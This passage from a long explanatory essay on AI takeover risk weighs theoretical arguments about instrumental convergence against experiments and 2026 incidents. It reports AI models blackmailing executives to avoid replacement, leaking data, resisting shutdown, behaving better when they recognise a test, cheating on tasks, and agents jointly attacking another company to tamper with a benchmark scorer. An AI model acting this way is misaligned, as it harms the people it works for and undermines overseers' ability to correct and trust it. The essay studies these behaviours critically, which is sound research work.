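Carlsmith's argument depends on the last claim, and Thorstad thinks most of the evidence supports only the first. More money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about states, which seek power without destroying every competitor. Even the claim that power helps needs clarification. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument requires an account of what it means to promote a goal, for instance whether a means must make success more probable.

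Thorstad then argues that the theorem doesn't close the gap. Its clearest result is that most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown, which a system could do by keeping a backup copy, without ruling anyone. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal systems would also accumulate resources at others' expense, but they don't prove it. By power they mean a good position from which to pursue one's goals, and a system that wanted to save the whales would seek that too. Thorstad is right that the theorem establishes little. Still, a system that resisted shutdown would be a serious problem even if its goals were harmless, because people could no longer correct its mistakes.

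In his next and more damaging example, he replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that a system can enter but never leave. Replacing D with ten such states in the four-state tree would make going right best in 10 cases out of 13. If the theorem is a forecast, developers could make a system safe by telling it about Dreamland. A defender could reply that a sophisticated system would realise that the dream states are nearly identical and value them about equally. But then the number of states no longer predicts what the system will do, so it doesn't matter that shutdown is only one state. Either way, the forecast depends on how the modeller divides the world into states.

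Thorstad also questions why anyone should care about rearranged preferences. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he nearly became one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more arrangements that favour crime, without making him any more likely to commit a crime. Neither his upbringing nor an AI's training assigns values at random.

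How far this reassures us depends on how reliably training gives AI systems good values. Thorstad accepts that it sometimes fails. One agent, rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys, but in places with many keys it collected them and ignored the chests. He argues that such failures depend on systems being simple, and that they become rarer and milder as systems grow more capable and train on more varied situations. As evidence, he asked the chatbot GPT-4o whether it would give every living person tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused on moral grounds. This shows that the model could recognise the problem when someone pointed it out, but it is much weaker evidence of what a system would do in the middle of a long task when nobody has raised the problem.

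### Which tendencies survive random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow grants the assumption most favourable to instrumental convergence, that an agent's desires are random. He finds that a rational agent would then be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires, or give it more options later. He doesn't find that it would probably seek survival or resources. Disempowering humans might even reduce its options, because it would have fewer agents to interact with.

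These biases may also be small. Gallow counts any probability above 1/N as a bias, where N is the number of choices, so a 2% chance of picking one of 100 options would qualify. The effect can be much larger in other models. In a tic-tac-toe position that Turner describes, five moves end the game at once and a sixth leaves five more endings open. The sixth move is best for half of all random goals, and each of the others is best for a tenth.

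One weakness of Gallow's model is that it treats how much an agent likes one possible world as independent of how much it likes any other. Real agents probably value similar worlds similarly. A system that wants a million paperclips would presumably be fairly happy with 999,999, so resources might help it in ways the model leaves out.

### Tarsney's narrower defence

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) thinks there is some truth in instrumental convergence and tries to state it without Turner's assumptions about reward. In his model, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over final outcomes. The agent's goals are random, so every outcome is equally likely to be its favourite, and it always maximises expected utility (the average value of the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities). He compares several meanings of "wider".

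| How option X gives more power than option Y | What an agent with random goals does |
|---|---|
| X allows everything Y allows, and more | Is more likely to choose X |
| X extends Y's range in every direction | Almost certainly chooses X |
| X allows everything Y allows, and more, once we relabel the outcomes | Is at least as likely to choose X, but sometimes no more likely |
| X extends Y's range in every direction, once we relabel the outcomes | Is more likely to choose X |

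Survival usually fits one of the first two rows, assuming a living agent could always get the same result as a dead one by doing nothing. But Tarsney admits that few real choices are like this, because most options close off some possibilities while opening others.

He also proves that no ranking of options by power can predict the more likely choice in every case. For example, suppose an agent has two options that affect the chances of four possible outcomes. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the rest equally likely. The second lets it raise any one outcome's chance to 1/2, leaving the rest with 1/6 each. An agent that dreads one outcome (worth 0) and is equally happy with the others (worth 1 each) expects 1 from the first option and 5/6 from the second. An agent that wants only one outcome (worth 1, with the others worth 0) expects 1/3 from the first and 1/2 from the second.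 We can't say which option an agent is more likely to choose without knowing more about its goals.

Tarsney limits the prediction that agents will seek power mainly to those with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power would tempt most agents unless their other prospects were already very good or the attempt required giving up too much. Suppose an agent values absolute power at 1 and a failed attempt at 0. If its prospects without power are worth 0.4, it will make an attempt that has more than a 40% chance of success, but if they are worth 0.95, it needs more than a 95% chance. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may predict relatively little in a world with many strong rivals, where nobody can get close to absolute power.

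He doesn't claim that training will give AI systems random goals, or that aligning them will be hard. One agent's power also doesn't always reduce another's, as Bales argued too. For example, if four friends all want mushrooms on their pizza, but each would give way to anyone who asked for something else, then each has absolute power over the order.

### The missing assumption about training

Forecasting from any of these results requires an assumption about which goals training produces. The same four-state tree gives very different predictions depending on that assumption.

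| Assumption about trained systems | Share that avoid shutdown |
|---|---|
| Each end state is equally likely to be a system's favourite | 75% |
| Training makes shutdown on request the favourite of 90% of systems | 10% |
| Training makes A, finishing the task, the favourite of 90%, and the rest divide evenly among B, C and D | 97% |

All three rows are compatible with the theorem. Duhem and Quine's problem of which assumption to blame for a failed prediction is smaller here, because the theorem has been proved. If researchers trained 100 systems, offered each the choice in the tree and saw 95 accept shutdown, that would be strong evidence against the assumption that every end state is equally likely to be the favourite.

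A result of 75 out of 100 would fit that assumption, but it could also have another cause, such as training that rewarded staying active. Researchers could separate these explanations by changing the number of end states. If the favourite is random, raising the number on the left from three to nine should raise the share of systems that avoid shutdown to 90%. Keeping three on the left but replacing shutdown with ten dream states should lower the share that go left to 23%. If the share hardly changed, the systems would have learned something about shutdown itself, and counting end states wouldn't explain their behaviour.

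Thorstad's claim that failures decrease with broader training can also be tested. Researchers could train successive generations of models towards the same intended goal, put them in unfamiliar situations and measure what share pursue a different goal. A falling share would count against Carlsmith's third premise, while a steady or rising one would support it.

Carlsmith's prediction needs a different test because it concerns what systems do once they have a bad goal. Researchers could give models such goals and tasks on which extra computing power or unauthorised access would help, check that the models recognise this, and then see whether they try to get either one. If capable models consistently did not, instrumental convergence as Carlsmith states it would be false of them. Experiments on language models bear on the argument mainly by testing this prediction.

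Researchers can't offer a model near-absolute power to test Tarsney's version, but they can vary the apparent chance of success and how much the model would lose by failing, then check whether it makes more attempts as the odds improve or the potential loss shrinks. A model that never tried, however good the odds, might be averse to seizing power, or it might not believe the offer was real.

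## What experiments and incidents show about AI motives

In 2023, researchers had few experiments to draw on. Hadshar (2023) surveyed the published work and interviewed six AI researchers, none of them sceptics, for *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*. She found the evidence for misaligned power-seeking "concerning but inconclusive".

Hadshar found strong evidence of specification gaming, in which a system satisfies its stated objective without doing what its designers wanted. For example, developers trained a healthcare algorithm to predict how much each patient would cost, as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. Black patients had worse access to care, so less money was spent on them, and the algorithm rated them as less sick than white patients even when they had more chronic illnesses. Hadshar found far fewer examples of systems that learned a wrong goal from a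 correct objective, and no public example of misaligned power-seeking. Several of the researchers she interviewed said their concern came mainly from theory and only in small part from experiments.

Since then, researchers have tested many language models for this kind of behaviour, and in 2026 AI agents attacked real organisations without anyone asking them to. The agents' motives are harder to establish. A motive here means a stable aim that can be used to predict what a system will do in new situations, whether or not the system feels anything.

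### Blackmail to avoid replacement

In 2025, Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers the role of an email agent at a fictional company. The agent could learn from the emails that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. Nobody told the models to do anything harmful. The experimenters varied whether the company planned to replace the agent and whether the company's plans conflicted with a goal in the agent's instructions, such as serving American interests. In a second scenario, the agent could leak military blueprints to a rival company that shared its goal. Each model went through each version 100 times.

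| Model | Blackmail, with replacement and goal conflict | Blackmail, with replacement only | Leaking, with goal conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | about 0% | 6% |

When the experimenters removed both the threat and the conflict, no model blackmailed anyone, and only one model leaked anything, in a single run. So something about the threat or the conflict, rather than opportunity alone, produced the misconduct.

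The second column is the most informative about motives. In that version, the replacement had the same priorities and performed better, so an agent that cared only about doing its job well should have welcomed it. GPT-4.1 fits that description, but Claude Opus 4 blackmailed almost as often as before. It might have put some value on its own survival, copied stories in which threatened machines fight back, or not believed the email about its successor. In some runs, models wrote that nobody could verify the successor's priorities, and in others that self-preservation was critical. Anthropic suspects a mixture of causes and can't say how much each contributed.

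A related experiment comes closer to measuring instrumental goals. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 eight goals, in four opposing pairs, in the leaking scenario. All eight led to some leaks, as we would expect if very different goals lead to the same means. But the rate was 84% for the goal of individual autonomy and 2% for the goal of putting ethical principles first. Leaking therefore depended heavily on the content of the goal, as we would expect from Goertzel's objection to instrumental convergence. Leaking also gave the agent no extra influence, so the experiment measured its willingness to break rules for a goal rather than its interest in power.

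Anthropic closed off the honest alternatives and kept revising the scenarios until two of its own models misbehaved often, so these percentages don't measure how often AI agents would blackmail people in a real office. Anthropic knew of no such case in real use at the time. But most of the other developers' models also blackmailed, even though nobody had tuned the scenarios to them, so the behaviour isn't specific to one company's training. Instructions not to use personal affairs as leverage reduced Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96% to 37%.

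### Survival or an unfinished task

Palisade Research, a nonprofit, tested whether models would let people shut them down. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, calls this the most comprehensive test of its kind. Thirteen models worked through a series of maths problems and learned partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

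The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. These rates fit poorly with Thorstad's earlier claim that failures become rarer as systems grow more capable. When Palisade added an instruction to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% only with an instruction that shutdown had priority over literally everything else.

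Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* proposes ambiguous instructions as a simpler explanation than a survival drive. In a similar experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the company's researchers changed the instructions step by step and ran each version 1,000 times. They counted only immediate compliance, a stricter standard than Palisade's.

| What the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Runs in which it complied at once |
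|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown until the message arrived | 7% |
| That it might receive a shutdown message and must comply | 84% |
| That shutdown took precedence over every other instruction, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and that they would wipe it and replace it with a newer model | 100% |
| To shut down only after it had submitted its answers | 100% |

A system that valued survival for its own sake should have resisted in the last two rows as well. There was no resistance in 1,000 runs, so the true rate in those versions is probably below 0.3%. The clarified instructions also eliminated resistance in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini.

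Gemini's behaviour is compatible with at least two other explanations. The model may not have known which instruction to follow, as Google DeepMind suggests. Or it may have resisted in order to finish the task, but complied when an instruction was clear enough. Palisade's researchers think that most of the resistance comes from a drive to finish the task. Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking a model, before it acts, which instruction has priority. If it answered correctly and still resisted, confusion wouldn't be the cause. Grok 4, which Google DeepMind didn't test, is the obvious model to try this on, because it still resisted in 67% of runs after Palisade had clarified that shutdown should happen even if it interrupted the task.

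The two explanations have different implications for theories of takeover. In the discussion of Google DeepMind's results, one reader argued that a model that avoids shutdown to finish a task is following exactly the logic of instrumental convergence, even if it currently gives more weight to explicit instructions. One of the investigators replied that this was only a narrow form of instrumental convergence, because the model's reasoning that shutdown would stop this particular task is different from a general tendency to preserve itself learned in training.

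The takeover argument doesn't need a general survival drive. But its narrow form predicts that an agent will stop resisting shutdown when its task ends, and Gemini always complied once it had submitted its answers. An agent with an unlimited goal, like Bales's stock-trading system, would have no such stopping point, and nobody has yet shown that clear instructions would restrain it.

Thorstad adds that Palisade's maths task involved no serious harm, so the result is weak evidence about whether a model would resist shutdown when its actions threatened a catastrophe. He also warns against drawing broad conclusions from a single task, especially since most of the stubborn resistance came from one of the thirteen models.

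Fortune (2026) reports that researchers at the University of California found models acting to keep other models from being shut down. Neither confusion nor an unfinished task easily explains this behavior. The researchers suggest that the models may be imitating how people protect each other, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. If models protect other models even when they gain nothing from it, imitation becomes a more plausible explanation for some of the blackmail as well.

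### Steady aims or erratic mistakes

A takeover would require an AI system to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail in that way or just behave erratically. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Incoherence here means the share of total error that comes from variance.

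Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 14 has an incoherence of 0, because it makes the same error every time. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 half the time is right on average, so its incoherence is 1. If a model answers 11 half the time and 15 half the time, its average is 13. Its squared bias is 9 and its variance is 4, so its incoherence is 4/(9 + 4), or about 31%.

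Hägele and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of models questions about science, general knowledge and AI safety, as well as software bugs to fix. They usually ran each item at least 30 times. Failures became more incoherent as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. This held even among runs on the same question, so harder questions can't be the whole explanation. But the length might not cause the incoherence, since a run might be long because the model had already gone wrong.

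Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions and somewhat less coherent on the hardest, though that last trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

This is evidence against the idea that greater capability automatically makes a system more single-minded. But the measure captures consistency across runs, not whether the model pursues a goal within one run. Suppose we score a run 1 if a model blackmails someone and 0 if it doesn't, and the right score is 0. A model that blackmails in a share p of runs has a squared bias of p² and a variance of p(1 − p), so its incoherence, the share of its error due to variance, is 1 − p. Claude Opus 4, with a blackmail rate of 96%, would be 4% incoherent. GPT-4o, with a rate of 15%, would be 85% incoherent,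 though its blackmail might have been just as deliberate each time it happened. A system that made a careful attempt to seize power in one run out of a hundred would count as 99% incoherent.

The tasks also had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues don't think the models had learned from badly specified rewards. They worry that with such rewards, bias would come to dominate as models improve. Specification gaming occurs when rewards are badly specified, so their results leave the best-documented kind of misalignment largely untested. Incoherence may also be fixable, since averaging the answers from several runs reduced variance without changing bias, although an agent can't average over actions it can't undo.

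### When a model recognises a test

All these experiments are harder to interpret if models can tell they are in an experiment. In another version of the blackmail experiment, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to decide whether the situation was real before acting. Out of 500 runs, the model wrote that the situation was real in 107 and that it was a test in 324. It blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs it called real and 6.5% of those it called a test.

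This suggests that good behaviour in tests may overstate how well a model would behave elsewhere. But as Anthropic points out, a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what drives its behaviour. The judgments about whether the scenario was real also weren't assigned at random, so a run already heading towards blackmail might have been more likely to include the claim that it was real. A better experiment would randomly vary how realistic the scenario is and compare the blackmail rates.

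If the difference is genuine, a clean record is much weaker evidence of safety when the model recognises the tests. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model never blackmails anyone or behaves as Claude Opus 4 did. If the model takes every test for a real situation, each clean run multiplies the odds that it behaves like Claude Opus 4 by 0.449, so ten clean runs cut those odds by a factor of about 3,000. If it recognises every test, each clean run multiplies the odds by 0.935, and ten roughly halve them. About twelve clean runs on recognised tests would provide as much reassurance as one on a test the model took for real.

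Recognising a test can also make a model's behaviour look worse. Google DeepMind found that in a third of the runs in which Gemini failed to comply at once, its reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. Among failures despite an advance warning, the share was 89%. A model that treats shutdown as a puzzle may look for a clever way around it because it thinks the experimenters want one. Evaluators therefore have to find out in each experiment whether test recognition is hiding bad motives or making behaviour look worse.

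### Lessons from ape-language research

Even well-designed tests can mislead researchers who expect a particular result. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests AI models, compare research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. They define scheming as the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals.

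A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Many researchers thought apes were close to mastering language. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded and counted everything his own chimpanzee, Nim, signed with his trainers. Nim's longest sequence was 16 signs of repeated requests for an orange, and Terrace found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs.

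Summerfield and colleagues see similar problems in AI research. In one often-repeated story, GPT-4 deceived a worker on the odd-job website TaskRabbit into thinking he was helping a blind person. Accounts often leave out that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and did the web browsing for the model. Another paper reported that models cheated at chess. The model o3 clearly did, since it tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, but the paper's definition of cheating also included unexpected moves, which might just have been bad ones.

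They also think researchers often use dramatic scenarios when a neutral control would be more informative. If experimenters tell a model to recommend one dessert but also tell it that another is better, it may waver between the two, which would alarm nobody. A model that wavers between solving maths problems and shutting itself down may be doing the same thing. Experimenters could test this by replacing the shutdown instruction with a harmless one, such as an instruction to change the subject. If models ignored the harmless instruction just as often, their resistance would not be specific to shutdown.

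The claim that models can tell when they are being tested draws similar criticism. In one experiment, models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary conversations, but that ability may not extend to their own situation. An image classifier can tell indoor scenes from outdoor ones without being able to tell whether its own computer is indoors. The objection applies less to Anthropic's experiment, in which Claude Opus 4 judged whether it was in a test and behaved differently depending on its answer.

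Anthropic's experiment had control conditions and reported rates for every model, which makes it stronger evidence than an anecdote. But it asked models to play a part in a dramatic story. Summerfield and colleagues compare this to an actor playing a gangster, whose performance doesn't predict how he behaves off stage. An AI agent playing a part could still do real damage, because it may have access to real email. The comparison is more useful for forecasting, because a stable motive should show up in very different situations, while a part depends on the story.

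### Two incidents in July 2026

In both of the main incidents of July 2026, which began in cybersecurity tests, AI agents took unauthorised action against real organisations. Neither incident involved a fictional story about an agent facing replacement.

In the first, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to The Decoder, OpenAI initially reported that they did it to steal solutions to a cybersecurity benchmark. METR and Redwood Research then examined about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and came to a different conclusion. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents most often joined the attack to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it or tamper with it. Less often, they joined to find solutions to particular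 tasks or to get shared infrastructure or credentials. They rarely seemed to want to deceive humans.

About 1,200 agents took part in the unauthorised communication that led to the attack, and 700 of them joined the attack. METR (2026) found that agents joined despite recognising that the attack was outside the scope of their tasks, so ignorance of the rules is an unlikely explanation. But the 700 decisions weren't independent, because most of the activity came from one internal OpenAI model and the agents were reading each other's messages. The incident is therefore closer to one observation than to 700 for estimating how often AI agents do such things.

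The incident also counts against a strong survival drive, and against the idea that each agent cared only about its own task, because some agents recruited others to end their runs to gather information for the group. The agents may have learned in training to work for a shared result, or they may have treated messages from other agents as instructions. Investigators could tell these explanations apart by rerunning parts of the test with messages from a source the agents had no reason to obey.

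In 2023, Hadshar found no public example of misaligned power-seeking. This incident comes close, since agents sought unauthorised access because it would help them get a better score. It looks like narrow instrumental reasoning on a large scale. Planned Obsolescence, a blog by one of the investigators, calls the attack a "major warning shot". A reader replied that the agents may simply have been trying very hard to complete the task. They can both be right, because a system doesn't need to want power in general to be dangerous if effort on a test is enough to produce an attack on another company. But agents that want a high score would be easier to predict, and perhaps to correct, than agents with long-term plans of their own.

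AISI discovered the second incident on 28 July. AISI had run one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and it counted 19 unauthorised actions by agents against real people or organisations, spread across 10 of those runs (8%). Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Five other models took none.

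The security expert Bruce Schneier calls this "genie behavior". If he means that the agents granted a wish too literally, this is specification gaming, for which Hadshar already had strong evidence, although the consequences here were more serious. The test conditions may also have contributed, since AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled some of the developers' safeguards. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that AISI named five possible contributing factors.

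If all seven models worked under those conditions, the conditions can't fully explain the actions, because nearly all the actions came from one model, Mythos 5. It may have been more inclined to break the rules, or just better at finding opportunities. Summerfield and colleagues draw the same distinction between propensity (what a system tends to do) and capability (what it is able to do). Evaluators could separate the two by checking how often the other models tried and failed. If those models tried as often as Mythos 5 did, more models will probably cause such incidents as their capabilities improve.

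METR has asked AI companies to record incidents like these and to investigate what motives lay behind the worst ones and how training produced those motives. Reading transcripts can help identify the motives, as the revised account of the Hugging Face attack shows, but learning how training produced them requires comparing models that developers trained in different ways.

### Alien drives or human ones

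Yudkowsky and Soares see a pattern in earlier cases of this kind. Their book's online appendix lists six pieces of evidence for the view that AI systems have "alien drives", which only mostly coincide with being helpful:

- Claude Opus 4 blackmailed and schemed in tests.
- Several models chose to let a person die in a fictional scenario of Anthropic's.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks.
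- xAI's Grok made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT became extremely sycophantic after an update.
- Chatbots drove some users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

Barnett and colleagues, who run the company Mechanize, accept these facts but consider all six behaviours distinctly human. They point out that people blackmail, cheat and flatter each other, and that Hitler was human. They also say such behaviour is rare. In their view, if superintelligent humans would be acceptable, AI systems morally similar to humans should be too.

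They are right that everything on the list is familiar. Such behaviour also seems rare in ordinary conversations, which fits the near-total lack of misconduct in Anthropic's control conditions. But behaviour that is rare overall can still be common under pressure. In the lethal scenario, which Anthropic calls extremely contrived, most models let the executive die at least half the time. Human-like motives aren't necessarily safe either, since some people seize power when they get the chance.

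Both readings can explain almost any single case. Yudkowsky and Soares could say that training on human text gives alien drives a human appearance, and Barnett and colleagues could find a human parallel for nearly any kind of misconduct. In the Hugging Face attack, for example, the cheating agents seem human because students cheat in exams too, but they seem alien because hardly any student would attack another company to find out how the examiner awards marks.

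Predictions made in advance would be harder to reinterpret to fit the results. The predictions in the table follow fairly naturally from the two readings, although neither side has committed to them.

| Test | If the drives are alien | If the drives are human-like |
|---|---|---|
| Developers train models more on rewards and less on human text | Misconduct becomes stranger and harder to predict | Misconduct still resembles familiar human failings |
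| Developers remove stories about blackmail and rebellious machines from the training data | Models find other harmful ways to reach the same ends | Harmful behaviour under threat becomes much less common |
| Researchers give models the same choice in many different settings | Models pursue the same unusual aim across settings | Models behave as a person in each role might |
| Volunteers play the email agent in Anthropic's scenario | Their choices differ greatly from the models' | Their choices follow a similar pattern |

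The last test would cost the least and would supply the baseline that Summerfield and colleagues say much of this research lacks. If most volunteers also chose blackmail once the honest options were gone, the scenario would explain more of the 96% rate than anything particular to Claude Opus 4. If hardly any did, Barnett and colleagues would have to explain why a model with human-like drives behaved so differently from people.

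## How forecasters have tried to state testable predictions

Neither side in the dispute about AI motives has committed to predictions about future experiments, but others in the wider debate have put dates and probabilities on theirs. In spring 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a nonprofit that studies how well people predict events, brought worried and sceptical forecasters together to look for questions whose answers would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the exercise in a peer-reviewed paper, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), and in a much longer report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

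FRI recruited 11 people for each side. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and the other two were experts. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of them. For two months, both groups read, argued online and met in pairs on video calls. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the typical concerned participant spent 31.

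The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

"Existential catastrophe" here meant either human extinction or at least a million years with a world population below one million or a world economy below $1 trillion a year. This definition excluded an AI takeover that left billions of people alive and well fed, as well as a permanent dictatorship with a healthy economy. One concerned participant lowered their forecast after deciding that some of the outcomes they feared were takeovers that the definition excluded.

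### How to score a crux

A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's estimate of the risk. Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes and turned the best into forecasting questions, nearly all with a deadline in 2030. One question was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar group would conclude that, outside the laboratory, the best AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off.

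Each participant estimated how likely a "yes" was and how likely a catastrophe would be after a "yes". The researchers calculated the rest. For example, a concerned participant with the alias Yael put the risk of catastrophe at 22.9%, the chance of a "yes" at 31.5%, and the risk after a "yes" at 30.5%. To be consistent, her risk after a "no" must be

(22.9 − 0.315 × 30.5) ÷ 0.685 = 19.4%.

Blake, a sceptic, gave much lower numbers.

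| | Risk now | Chance of "yes" | Risk after "yes" | Risk after "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yael | 22.9% | 31.5% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Blake | 0.20% | 15% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Gap between them | 22.7 points | | 30.3 points | 19.2 points |

Rosenberg and colleagues scored each question in two ways. One is the value of information, which is how much a person expects the answer to reduce their uncertainty. A standard measure of uncertainty about an event with probability p is −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). For Yael this is 0.5381 now and would average 0.5307 once she knew METR's answer. That is a fall of about 1.4%, where a fall of 100% would mean she learned for certain whether the catastrophe happens.

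The value of discrimination is how much the answer to a question is expected to narrow the gap between two people's forecasts. Blake and Yael disagree about how likely a "yes" is, so the researchers combined their estimates into one of 22%. The gap would be 30.3 points after a "yes" and 19.2 points after a "no", so the expected gap is 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.6 points. That is roughly one point less than the gap before the answer is known. The published score measures disagreement on a logarithmic scale and gives a reduction of 5.35%.

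Even this small reduction depends on whose estimate of the probability of a "yes" is right. If we use Yael's 31.5%, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points, because nobody can expect new evidence to move their forecast in a particular direction. The two would converge on average only if a "yes" is less likely than Yael thinks. So the disagreement would narrow mainly because Yael would be reassured if METR found nothing.

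### Which questions did best

The METR question was still the best one for narrowing disagreement between sceptics and concerned participants. It scored highest for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, while the runner-up, about AI systems writing and deploying new AI, scored highest for only seven. The median sceptic gave a "yes" answer to the METR question a 1% chance, but said it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%.

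Each group most wanted to know whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned group's best question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk by 2030. If they did, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 6%. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered this question wouldn't change their estimates at all, so the question would be expected to widen the gap between the groups. The sceptics' best question was whether the median superforecaster would put the risk of extinction at 5% or more in 2030.

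Questions like these score well because other people's opinions would reflect evidence that nobody can foresee yet. But the questions don't identify that evidence, so they are of little use for designing a test.

Some popular topics were useless as cruxes. The median participant in each group wouldn't have changed their forecast if the US economy grew by an average of 4% a year, or if researchers published four peer-reviewed examples of AI models showing instrumental convergence. The concerned group gave the second a 65% chance of happening by 2030, and the sceptics gave it 14%. One concerned participant explained that such behaviour wasn't hard to demonstrate, and another said the answer would depend too much on who was judging. This suggests that experiments on blackmail and shutdown may do only a limited amount to settle the argument, even when the results are striking.

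Participants disagreed even about whether some evidence pointed to a higher or lower risk of catastrophe. Ten of the 22 thought a catastrophe would be more likely if the world economy grew by more than 15% in any year before 2070, eight thought it would be less likely, and four saw no effect. Some argued that such growth would require people to have AI under control, while others took it as a sign that AI had become dangerously powerful.

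### Why two months of argument changed so little

The two groups don't seem to disagree mainly because they misunderstand each other. At the end of the project, each group could list the other's best arguments much as the other group did. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them did so because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts for substantive reasons and four lowered them.

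Scholars who work with their opponents seldom report a complete change of mind. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* describes a survey in which about 34% reported some change in beliefs, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated. FRI's participants also had no new experiment to look at and could only exchange arguments. The sceptics doubted that long theoretical arguments helped with forecasting.

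A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%. Both groups could also be right about the years to 2030 and still disagree about the rest of the century to 2100.

Much of the disagreement was about timing. FRI also asked about a broader set of bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and a severe fall in people's well-being.

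| When AI first causes one of these outcomes | Concerned median | Sceptical median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Never in that period | 60% | 70% |

The two groups nearly agree over a thousand years. Both also gave a roughly 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the sceptics expected this in 2450. The sceptics pointed to slow progress in robotics, delays in adoption and a long tail of tasks that would still need people. These claims are about what happens after AI becomes very capable, so they are hard to check by 2030.

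### What has happened to the questions since

Most of the questions stay open until 2030, and events up to late 2026 haven't clearly settled any of the leading ones. In the Hugging Face attack, agents gained unauthorised access to another company's systems, but METR's question requires a finding that models can also copy themselves and avoid deactivation. Another of the concerned group's best cruxes was whether two major powers would declare war on each other, which hasn't happened.

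One question, which has become hard to judge, asks whether a developer will try to disable or destroy an expensive AI system after it displays power-seeking behaviour. Someone who expected a "yes" could count OpenAI's 11-day training pause in September 2026. A sceptic could reply that a temporary pause doesn't disable anything and that the model was only trying to finish a task. One reviewer of the FRI study had warned that people would picture different events when they read the same question.

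Another question is easier to score: whether the US government will require tests before companies release AI systems. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so it doesn't count. The concerned group gave such a requirement an 80% chance by 2030, while the sceptics gave it 10%. The outcome will clearly favour one group's forecast, although neither group's median participant thought it would affect the risk. FRI has published everyone's forecasts and its code in *adversarial-collab*, so outsiders can score the forecasts in 2030.

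### AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology

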